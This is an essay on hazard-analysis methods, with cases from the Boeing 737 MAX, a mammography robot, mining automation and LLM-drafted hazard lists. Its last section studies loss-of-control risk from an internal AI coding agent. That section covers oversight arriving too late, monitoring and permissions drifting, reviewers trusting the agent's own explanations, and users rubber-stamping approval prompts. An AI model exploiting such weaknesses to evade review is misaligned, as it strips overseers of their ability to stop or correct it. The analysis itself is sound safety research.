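Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the "cutout" position for the rest of the flight. Data from the Ethiopian aircraft, which crashed four months later, were consistent with the crew having moved the switches back. A written warning based on a real accident was evidently not enough to make pilots respond as the safety assessment assumed.

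In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to check such assumptions, as well as design standards for systems that show pilots what to do first.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* reports that the FAA approved design and training changes in November 2020, allowing US airlines to fly the MAX again, and that Congress required the agency to review and update its rules and guidance on flight-deck human factors. A committee recommended testing several failure modes with the skills expected of real crews, and using airlines' feedback to check the safety assessment. The FAA (2022) responded that it would evaluate its regulations, policy and industry standards.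 The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* says that the agency is expanding its evaluation of manufacturers' assumptions about people, including pilots' response times. With a rule that took effect in September 2024, the FAA (2024) aimed to make requirements for system safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent.

Progress on alerts has been slower. In October 2024 the FAA's research advisory committee was still urging the agency to begin research on crew alert design as soon as possible, and expected the work to take several years (FAA REDAC, 2024).

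Manufacturers have written some guidance themselves. In December 2024, GAMA, a trade association for aircraft makers, published a method for predicting flight crews' errors, according to its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page. A year later it published a guide to choosing pilots for tests. These documents address the right problem, but their publication does not show that manufacturers now make better predictions.

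### A robot for breast screening

Engineers at the University of York are analysing a robot before any patient has used it in a clinic. The robot, MammoBot, has two arms that support people with reduced upper-body strength during a mammogram. Radiographers cannot hold patients in position themselves because of the radiation. The radiographer directs the robot and approves its movements, and the patient can stop it by saying "stop".

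Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, began by mapping the procedure. A radiographer on the team explained current practice in workshops, roboticists said what the arms could do, and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association described difficulties patients might have. The team then drew the procedure as a diagram with eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

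This is a model of future work based partly on knowledge of present work. But many of the people the robot is for cannot currently have a mammogram, so even an observer who spent months in a screening clinic might see few of them. The representatives' experience was therefore especially useful.

The team then applied SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a relative of HAZOP that uses five guide words to ask how each step could go wrong. The published tables cover 18 actions and decisions and list 77 deviations:

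| Guide word | What goes wrong | Deviations | Rated "high" hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A step does not happen when it should | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | A step happens when it should not | 18 | 8 |
| Early | A step happens too soon | 12 | 7 |
| Late | A step happens too late | 14 | 2 |
| Value | The data, force or setting is wrong | 15 | 9 |

With this robot, acting early is much more dangerous than acting late, because moving before the patient is ready could hurt someone, while moving late mostly makes the patient uncomfortable. The two "late" deviations with a high rating both concern stopping. In one, the robot is slow to detect a fault, and in the other, it is slow to obey a request to stop. A rule that slowed everything down would therefore make some of the worst hazards worse.

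Next, the team used STPA to examine what the radiographer and the patient might do. They found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated "high", and seven common errors that could occur at any stage. A radiographer might approve the patient's posture before the patient is still, or take the X-ray too soon. A patient might think the procedure is over and move before the arms have returned to a safe position. The common errors include misread system states, unclear feedback and too much trust in the automation.

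The team refined all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. For example, the X-ray now stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. Of the 27 requirements, the team attributes 13 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. These counts do not show how much each method would have missed by itself, because the team had already covered technical faults with SHARD and deliberately left them out of the STPA.

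The tables also do not attribute hazards to particular people, so it is hard to tell how much the clinicians and patient representatives contributed. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis relies on a modelled workflow and expert assumptions, and that their severity ratings are qualitative. They plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials.

The new requirements raise the envisioned world problem again. The radiographer must now give at least three confirmations for a mammogram with three standard views. The team lists alert fatigue in its tables as a reason radiographers might ignore warnings. After a few hundred patients, a radiographer may confirm out of habit, and neither the workshops nor the diagram could show how soon that would happen.

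### Substitutes for watching real use

Simulators let researchers stage rare failures safely, but for finding hazards, a realistic task probably matters more than a realistic cockpit. Palmer's study revealed a problem because crews flew whole missions and operated the autopilot as they normally would, whereas pilots in Boeing's test had only a single symptom to respond to.

A small study can also miss a rare problem. If a problem affects 1% of crews, a study of 22 crews has about a 20% chance of revealing it, since 1 − 0.99²² is about 0.20. If it affects 10% of crews, the chance is about 90%. The choice of pilots can distort the result too. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) calls including representative users a core best practice. Test pilots may not be representative, because they may be unusually good at diagnosing a strange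 failure.

**Predecessor systems** provide evidence from real use. An engineer designing a new cockpit alert can learn from the radar study of TCAS that many pilots respond later than the standard assumes. But people can also carry over an old assumption without checking it. Boeing's four assumptions came from guidance for earlier aircraft, and MCAS introduced a new situation in which they could be wrong.

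**Prototypes** are good for testing physical requirements. The York team tested MammoBot on a 50-kilogram mannequin and confirmed that it needed two arms, each able to support 8 to 14 kilograms. A member of the research team also tried it. These tests are unlikely to show whether patients would panic when the arms move, because a mannequin cannot react and a roboticist is used to robots. Patients will use the robot only about once every three years and will have little chance to get used to it, so researchers would need to test it with people who have never seen it.

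**Staged trials** come closest to observation. In *Evaluation in Context*, a chapter on air traffic control automation, Harwood and Sanford argue that nobody can foresee every interaction in a new system, so its requirements may have to change once it is operating. However, the first users bear the risk of any hazards the analysts missed.

Strigini (2023) shows how to estimate the risk that remains when a safety argument might be wrong. Suppose engineers are 90% confident in an argument that a system causes at most one accident in a million missions. If the argument is wrong, the accident rate could be anything. In the worst case, an accident would then be certain, so the 10% chance of a wrong argument makes the risk on the first mission about one in ten.

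Each safe mission makes the worst cases less likely. Let *q* be the accident rate if the argument is wrong, and *n* the number of safe missions so far. If missions are independent and the rate stays constant, the risk on the next mission is about:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

Choosing the value of *q* that makes this as large as possible gives:

| Safe missions so far | Highest possible risk on the next mission |
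|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 in 10 |
| 100 | About 1 in 2,550 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |

This is a good argument for starting with a few users under close supervision. It is also a reason not to expand quickly, because even after 10,000 safe missions the risk could be about five times what the engineers claimed. If people become careless as they get used to the system, the rate will not stay constant and the table will understate the risk.

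Counting safe missions also ignores what happens during them. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same false reading, but its crew regained control and landed, so the flight would count as safe. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and another warning light. The engineer could not have learned from those reports that the stabilizer had repeatedly moved by itself.

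A trial of MammoBot should therefore record more than injuries. For example, it could measure how long radiographers take to give each confirmation, since a radiographer who confirms within half a second is probably doing so out of habit, without checking.

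## What comparative studies of the methods show

The York engineers divided the analysis of MammoBot between SHARD and STPA, whereas a comparative trial applies each method to the whole of the same system. Researchers have run few such trials, and most measure how much analysts like a method or how well analysts agree with each other, which is easier than measuring how many real hazards they find.

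### Three workshops on mining automation

In 2015 an autonomous haul truck collided with a water cart at a mine and slightly injured the cart's driver. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, cite the accident as a reason to look for better methods. In 2021 they held three one-day workshops, on autonomous haul trucks, automated longwall coal mining and a remotely operated coal plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each and tried four methods:

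- HAZID, a conventional review in which a team lists unwanted events with their causes, consequences and controls;
- FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking of how serious each failure is;
- SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), which grew out of cognitive work analysis and asks how people might choose to handle a situation;
- STPA.

SAfER gives analysts seven general strategies as prompts. For a water-cart driver who meets an autonomous truck at a junction, they might produce these answers:

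| Strategy | What the driver might do |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Put off calling the control room |
| Intuitive | Brake without thinking, as for a truck with a driver |
| Arbitrary choice | Panic and swerve |
| Imitation | Cross in front of the truck because colleagues do |
| Cue-based | See the truck slow down and assume it is giving way |
| Compliance | Keep the distance that the site's procedure requires |
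| Analytical reasoning | Work out from the truck's route where it will turn |

The analysts then ask what each strategy could lead to, and whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate it. An engineer who applied "imitation" to the lane-keeping assistant might well think of drivers who don't signal because nobody else does.

Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5. The effectiveness score combines the answers to three questions, about finding threats to workers, judging how serious the threats are and deciding what to do about them.

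| Method | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. Nobody collected the final surveys from the haul-truck workshop, and only about two to five people answered each question after the other two workshops. SAfER's average appears to come from 24 ratings by eight people. If one of them had rated it a point lower on each question, SAfER would have tied with STPA. Hassall also helped develop SAfER, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

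The project's summary seems to mix up two results. In it, Hassall and colleagues write that participants found HAZID most useful for identifying threats and SAfER most useful for judging the size of impacts. But in the survey data, participants in both workshops rated SAfER above HAZID for threats and HAZID above SAfER for impacts.

Hassall and colleagues also measured how far participants agreed, using a ratio that is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 1 when the ratings are spread evenly over all five levels. STPA's ratings were the least scattered, so the researchers suggest that it might perform best in a larger trial. But they acknowledge that the measure overstates agreement in small groups. Three people who gave three different ratings would score only 0.68, because three ratings cannot cover five levels.

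Participants had 75 minutes for each method, always in the order HAZID, FMECA, SAfER, STPA. By the time they started STPA at 2:15 in the afternoon, they knew the system better than they had in the morning but were probably more tired. None had received formal training in SAfER or STPA, and no workshop completed a SAfER analysis. The STPA at the aircraft factory took about 300 hours, compared with the 75 minutes allowed in these workshops.

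The most relevant result for this comparison is that all four methods identified similar information. The choice of method may matter less than the methods' advocates think, or people who had thought of a hazard during HAZID may have written it down again under STPA. Using a separate group for each method would have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers had trouble finding enough people who could spare even one day.

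Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method was enough and propose a hybrid:

1. The team agrees on the scope and draws a diagram of how people and machines interact, as in STPA.
2. For an existing system, the team runs a HAZID. For a new one, it takes each command in the diagram, uses STPA's questions to find ways it could fail, and rates the causes and effects as in FMECA.
3. The team uses a revised SAfER to ask how people might act, and ranks the risk of each strategy and of any missing or misleading indicator.

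The second step makes sense because, as participants pointed out, HAZID relies on people who know a system's history, and a new system has none. Nobody in the project tested the hybrid, and none of its steps requires a visit to a mine.

### A drilling robot and an emergency brake

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, in *Teaming with industrial cobots*, analysed one that carries a heavy drill on an arm mounted on a wheeled platform. The operator stands with their back to the robot and guides the drill with two handles. The platform drives itself between jobs, stays still while the operator uses the arm to lift things, and follows the operator sideways from hole to hole during drilling. It must not drive towards the wall while the operator is between it and the wall.

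The researchers drew a control structure for STPA but left the later steps to a separate paper. They also built a FRAM model and used EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which maps tasks, information and agents as networks. All three methods highlighted mode changes. An operator who grips both handles to move the arm also helps determine how the platform will behave, perhaps without realising it.

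Each method also added something:

- The control structure helped them trace what happens if drilling dust covers a safety sensor. The sensor sends bad feedback, and the safety controller stops the robot.
- The FRAM model had 23 functions. It showed that guiding the arm by hand was at most two steps away from every other group of functions, so a change there could spread widely.
- EAST produced numbers. Managing the modes had the most connections to other tasks, while handling the arm and drilling had the most incoming links. The researchers suggest that many incoming links could mark a place where an operator has too much to deal with at once.

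These differences are mostly in how the methods describe the same problem. For example, when the researchers traced the dust through the FRAM model, it led to the same stop. They had invented the scenario, including the rules for changing modes, from a press release and a video, so the agreement among the three methods is not independent evidence that modes are the robot's main problem. They present the study as a demonstration and say a real analysis would need designers, operators and supervisors.

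Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered four methods for a car's automatic emergency brake and evaluated their suitability for automated vehicles, using a framework that psychologists and business researchers use to explain why people adopt a technology. This evaluation can help a carmaker choose a method that its engineers will accept, but it does not test which hazards each method finds. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a similar collision-avoidance system and concluded that the two delivered similar results.

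### Scoring analysts against a reference list

In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber question judging methods by users' opinions. Workshop participants can say that a method felt thorough, but they cannot take account of a hazard that none of them thought of. Stanton and Baber recommend signal detection theory, in which researchers compare an analyst's answers with a reference, such as an expert's list.

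Suppose there are 100 possible risks. An expert lists 20 of them and an analyst lists 20, but only 10 are on both lists:

| | On the expert's list | Not on the expert's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the analyst's list | 10 hits | 10 false alarms |
| Not on the analyst's list | 10 misses | 70 correct rejections |

The analyst agrees with the expert about 80 of the 100 items. That sounds good, but an analyst who listed nothing would also agree about 80. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes all four cells into account. With *H* for hits, *M* for misses, *F* for false alarms and *C* for correct rejections, it is:

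(*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*))

Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0. The analyst in the example scores (700 − 100) / 1,600, or 0.375.

Correct rejections make the score less reliable, because nobody knows how many things an analyst has rightly left out. If the researcher had started with 1,000 possible risks, the same two lists would give 970 correct rejections and a score of 0.49, even though the analyst had done no better. Scores are therefore easiest to compare within one experiment, and even then only if the methods have similar numbers of possible answers.

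### How well analysts agree

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, tested STPA, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. Analysts use Net-HARMS to identify risks in individual tasks and new risks that emerge when those risks combine. They use EAST-BL to examine what happens when links in an EAST network break. The researchers measured reliability by having the same participants repeat their analyses, and validity by comparing their results with a reference analysis.

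All three methods achieved only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them. On the scale the team published with a later study, 0.2 is weak, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is strong, so the scores were probably between 0.2 and 0.5. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but a longer list can also contain more false alarms.

The large difference between two analyses by the same person is the most direct evidence against Leveson's claim that STPA finds a superset of what other techniques find. At least one of the analyses probably missed something the method can find. The claim might still be true of STPA done by an ideal analyst, but a company has to rely on the analysts it has.

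The later study is more detailed, but it covers accident analysis. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, asked 30 people to analyse the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The participants used three methods for an hour each and repeated the work four weeks later. AcciMap, which comes from Rasmussen, arranges causes by level, from equipment up to government, and links them. CAST is the counterpart of STPA for analysing past accidents. AcciNet attaches causes to a network of tasks.

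The researchers compared each participant's two attempts. They also compared ten experienced safety practitioners with one another:

| Method | Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | Different people (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

CAST was significantly more consistent between people. But for CAST, participants received a finished control structure and a list of 17 causes to place in it, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet. Some of CAST's advantage may come from the shorter list, and the researchers suggest that the ready-made diagram and simple categories helped.

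Participants often disagreed with their own earlier work when they repeated an analysis, even though they did not have to find causes or draw a control structure, the steps where they could have disagreed most. With AcciMap, they reproduced only about 36% of the links between causes on average. With CAST, they usually put a cause in the same part of the diagram (66%) but were less consistent about the type of control or feedback failure (43%).

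The low scores partly reflect inexperience. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes the 30 participants as expert analysts, but only two rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training. People who use one method for years would probably be more consistent, but many companies train their engineers in a similar short course.

### Pooling several analysts

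Disagreement between analysts can be useful if they miss different things. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' results.

Suppose, for illustration, that each analyst finds 40% of the real risks and also lists 10% of the things that are not risks. If analysts make their mistakes independently, five of them together will list 92% of the real risks (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92) and 41% of the things that are not risks.

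Hulme and colleagues warn that those extra false alarms can lead to wasted or even harmful safety measures. I think they are usually worth accepting early in a design, when checking a doubtful hazard takes an hour of discussion and missing a real one may kill someone. But analysts' mistakes are seldom independent. If five engineers at the same carmaker all imagine a tired driver on a motorway, pooling their lists will not add hazards involving cyclists.

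A single good method can also do as well as several combined. In a test of ways to predict pilots' errors, Stanton and co-authors found that pooling several analysts and methods gave more sensitive predictions than three of the four methods used alone, but not more sensitive than the fourth, a checklist called HET.

### What an expert answer key can prove

Dallat and colleagues then asked specialists to examine the participants' false alarms, and the specialists judged that some might be credible risks. The two lead researchers had written the expert analysis used to score the participants and had specialists review it, so even a reviewed expert analysis can leave out real risks.

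Risks that the expert overlooked can change a score considerably. An analyst who thought of the cyclist would lose marks if the expert had not. Suppose that five of the ten false alarms in the earlier example are real risks missing from the expert's key. Correcting the key would give the analyst 15 hits and 5 false alarms, and raise the score from 0.375 to 0.58.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that hazard analysis has no single correct answer, and that five experienced engineers would build five different fault trees of the same system because they would divide it up differently and draw on different experience. This is plausible, but Siddique does not test it. Engineers can also agree on what the hazards are but disagree about how to arrange them.

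Comparing a trainee's analysis with an expert's is a fair test of whether trainees can do what their teachers do. It can also prove that an analysis is incomplete, if the trainee missed something that everyone accepts as a hazard once they see it, but it cannot prove that an analysis is complete or that one method finds more of the hazards that experts overlook. Hulme reports in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet did not reach satisfactory validity when compared with an expert analysis. This is strong evidence that newly trained analysts differ from the expert, but weaker evidence that the expert is right.

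### A ticket machine and its users

Researchers can judge a method without relying on an expert's opinion by comparing its predictions with what people do. In *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, Baber and Stanton predicted the errors people would make with a ticket vending machine, using two methods in which an analyst works through a task step by step and considers what could go wrong. The predictions compared favourably with errors observed in real use, and the methods took far less time than observation to reach a comparable level of performance.

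Baber and Stanton's result favours starting from a model, at least for simple machines. A ticket machine has few buttons, nearly all its users want the same thing, and they finish within minutes. A pilot and an autopilot can reach many more combinations of states. Baber and Stanton were also predicting errors, most of which would make a passenger lose some time or money, so their result doesn't show how well either approach finds rare combinations of states that kill someone.

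None of the hazard-analysis trials described above had a comparable field-observation arm. In the mining workshops, people who knew mines discussed hypothetical operations. The FRAM model and the control structure of the drilling robot came from the same press release and video, so the comparison was between two notations for imagined work. These trials compare ways of modelling and give only indirect evidence on whether to start from a model or from observation.

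A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours. One group would work from the design documents, and the other would spend most of its time with the operators. After a year or two, the researchers would check which group had listed the problems that turned up in incident reports.

### Language models as analysts

STPA produces long lists from fixed questions, which makes it an obvious job for a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, all taken from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the results:

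| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The unsafe control actions look reasonable, such as the automatic brake operating during take-off. The 98% score for loss scenarios is much too generous. The researchers had included hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The judges marked "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection" as correct and useful for an aircraft's brakes, although the researchers had defined an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system. If the judges had rejected all 22 scenarios on that ground, the score would have been 54%.

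Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook. They did not count the hazards that GPT-4o missed. Newer models would very likely write better entries, but a test that checks only whether each entry is acceptable would give full marks to a model that listed 50 sensible hazards and omitted the worst one.

Their second experiment supports the doubts about answer keys. They asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses and compared its links with the handbook's. For a radiation therapy machine, half of its links were not in the handbook. But the handbook has no link between unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient and physical injury to a patient or non-patient, which seems an obvious omission.

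Siddique cites several other tests. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote using GPT-4. In another, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios that four language models produced for a HAZOP were valid. These results are dated because companies have since replaced the models tested.

### Reviewing a machine's list

Siddique's main concern is that a machine-drafted hazard list can narrow an engineer's thinking even if every entry is correct. An engineer who receives a list for a lane-keeping assistant, covering worn paint, a dirty camera and a failed motor, may spend the afternoon checking those hazards and never think about cyclists. Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow." It has four causes: the list frames the problem, checking it takes time, engineers doubt any hazard the machine did not mention, and managers shorten the schedule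 because the draft took only minutes.

Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If reviewing the AI's list did not affect the engineer, he or she would also find 85% of the hazards it missed, and together they would find about 95%. Siddique instead multiplies the engineer's ability by 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for time spent checking, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. The engineer then finds less than 9% of what the AI missed, and the total is:

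0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

The calculation gives these results for different ways of working:

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI writes the list, one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI only formats and cross-checks it | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
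| One engineer finishes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

This result is theoretical. Siddique says that the numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The supporting evidence comes from other work, including a field experiment in which 758 consultants did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. The calculation also multiplies the four effects together, which assumes that they don't overlap. An engineer who spends most of the day checking entries may be doing so partly because the schedule is short, and the calculation would then count the same lost time twice.

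The comparison between ways of working is not quite fair either, because Siddique gives the separate analysis three engineers and the review only one. With three reviewers, the same formula gives 73% instead of 68%. In the separate analysis, the AI adds only about 0.2 percentage points to what the three engineers would find without it, so nearly all the advantage comes from having more people. Siddique also seems to make an arithmetic slip in writing that reviewing an AI's list does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards by itself. The formula gives about 84%.

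The advice to write one's own list before looking at the machine's is easy to follow and sensible even if the numbers are wrong. Researchers could measure the effect fairly easily by removing some known hazards from a machine-made list, giving it to engineers to review and counting how many of the missing hazards they notice. With Siddique's starting figures, an engineer would have to find about 57% of the missing hazards for reviewing the list to work as well as starting from a blank page.

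## AI agents and decision tools analysed both ways

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits files and runs commands for a developer. The developer may approve each command, let the agent work alone and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or just read the finished code. A caseworker who sees a program's recommendation while deciding a welfare claim also shares control with that program. In 2026 researchers published hazard analyses of both arrangements, and others gathered records of how developers supervise their agents.

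### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed an agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They were concerned with a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They pieced together a generic company from public safety policies, risk reports and laws, and assumed that it already had the usual safeguards, such as human code review, monitoring and limits on the agent's access.

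Alongside STPA and FRAM, they used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. STECA analysts check a concept of operations, a document describing how people intend to run a system before engineers have designed it in detail. For each control action, they record who takes it, which process it affects and what feedback shows whether it worked. If any of this information is missing, they treat the gap as a finding. They also check whether the safety responsibilities are adequate and whether the controllers coordinate.

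AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public material. Their table has 21 control actions, and checking it produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public material was fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, where most of the doubts concerned quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code. It was much thinner on governance:

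- Four control actions have no named controller. They include pausing or restricting a model when people lose confidence in it, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator.
- The documents describe mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent, but not who writes those rules and keeps them up to date.
- An executive can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has a matching power to cut its use back.

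The last gap is less clear than the others, because in the researchers' own table the same executive can also restrict the scope of a model's deployment. The lack of feedback is better supported, because five of the 21 control actions have no feedback channel, including both of the executive's decisions.

The researchers then compared their requirements with research, press reports and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They don't claim that the missing controllers don't exist in practice, since a company may have put someone in charge of pausing a model without telling the public. STECA therefore gives a regulator a good list of questions, but an empty cell is weak evidence of a hazard until somebody answers those questions.

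### A stop command that comes too late

The STPA has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The team and the engineer control the agent, which controls the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced dangerous output. This can happen without anything breaking. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that the team may see the problem at once but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or that the warning may be waiting in a queue.

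Suppose the team needs half an hour to review an alert. That is soon enough if the agent has written a faulty draft that nobody has accepted yet, but not if it has deleted customers' data. The researchers therefore require oversight to be faster than any safety-relevant action by the agent. Where it isn't, the company has to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. The review time, like the deadline for a pilot's response to TCAS, has to come from measurements of real work.

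This analysis lists seven commands but omits an important one, approving an action. The engineer's commands are stopping the agent, giving it instructions and changing its permissions. The table therefore has no entry for an engineer who approves a dangerous command, although the researchers assumed that people usually have to approve commands outside a permitted list. Approval does appear in their FRAM model, where it can vary from careful to automatic, so they knew about it but left it out of one of their diagrams.

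A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios. After a check, another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

### Controls that weaken through ordinary use

The FRAM model has six functions. Four are everyday activities: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes and runs code, people and automated tests decide whether to accept the changes, and a monitoring team and its software look for worrying behaviour. The researchers treated the other two, providing computing infrastructure and setting policies, mostly as a stable background. From the links between the functions they derived four patterns:

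| Pattern | How ordinary work weakens control |
|---|---|
| Controls drift together | People add exceptions to permissions, drop alerts that seldom find anything and review more code in the same time |
| The company replaces the model | The new agent behaves differently, but the monitoring still suits the old one |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | People judge new code against older code, tests and documentation that the agent also wrote |
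| The explanation comes with the code | A reviewer checks whether the code matches the agent's explanation, when it needs an independent judgement |

Drift is especially dangerous when the same pressures act on every control. Suppose a developer, a reviewer and a monitor each independently miss one harmful change in ten. All three then miss one in 1,000. If growing workloads double each one's miss rate to one in five, all three miss one in 125, which is eight times as many.

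Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. The main weakness of the four they kept, which they acknowledge, is that FRAM calls for direct observation of work-as-done, whereas their "analysis is based on public documents and models Work-as-Imagined."

Nobody checked whether reviewers at any company rely on the agent's explanation, or how quickly permissions accumulate. In this study, all three methods therefore started from a model, and any agreement between them is about the same documents. To find out whether the drift is happening, a company would need records such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

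The researchers propose running STECA first, then STPA and finally FRAM, because this order follows a system's development from concept to use. They ran the three in parallel themselves and recommend testing the order. It makes sense for a system that nobody uses yet, but a company whose developers already work with an agent has no reason to leave observation until last. An analyst who had watched the developers for a day would probably have put approval into the control structure.

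### A welfare tool and its public register

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people wrote from welfare law, so it is much more predictable than a language model. The city describes it in a public algorithm register, meant to show citizens and their advocates how the government uses algorithms.

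The researchers drew a preliminary map from the register and other documents. They also consulted four municipal staff, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil-society organisations. Six of the eight annotated the map in three-hour workshops, and the researchers combined the results into a control structure for STPA.

| Subject | What the register showed | What participants added |
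|---|---|---|
| The decision | A caseworker has the final say | The register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide |
| Data | Which datasets Avola uses | A check may fail because a citizen's record is out of date |
| Complaints | The city's complaints procedure and freedom of information requests | People can also go to the ombudsman, the data protection authority or a court, and few ordinary citizens would manage an information request |
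| Risk assessments | The city has completed two of them | Nobody outside can tell who took part, when, or whether the results apply to the current version |
| Oversight | The laws that Avola applies | Aldermen commission the tool and rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve it |

The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. The staff were less interested in how the system worked than in what happened to the citizen, and a control structure shows little of that.

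According to de Troya and colleagues, the register alone would not have revealed three hazards, which their own table lists as losses: wrongful denial of benefits, deterioration of Avola's performance, and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. The scenarios connect the three. An applicant's record is out of date, and Avola recommends refusal. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because the program supposedly just implements the law. The applicant's complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody compares complaints across cases, the developer never learns that the error keeps happening. An ombudsman who investigates finds that the city tested the rules before using them, but does not find out what the tests were.

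The claim about the register is partly convincing. The participants clearly supplied details that the register lacked, such as the out-of-date record. But any analyst would worry about wrongful denial in a welfare tool, and the researchers use that risk as their example when they explain STPA. They did not test what a separate team would find using the register alone. Some of the most useful information came from an unpublished rights assessment that the city let them read. When the city was asked how it measured Avola's errors, it had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

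No caseworkers or welfare applicants took part in the workshops, and nobody watched a caseworker use Avola. It is therefore still a hypothesis that caseworkers trust it too much, perhaps because they are short of time or would have to justify disagreeing. The workshop participants' knowledge improved the model, but it did not make the analysis observation-first. Counting how often caseworkers overrule Avola, then interviewing some who never do, would test the hypothesis about trust, which is the weakest part of the scenario.

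### What people do when an agent asks for permission

Researchers know much more about how developers supervise coding agents, because the agents' software records nearly everything that passes between developer and agent. Claude Code, a widely used agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

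Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure does not prove much by itself, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

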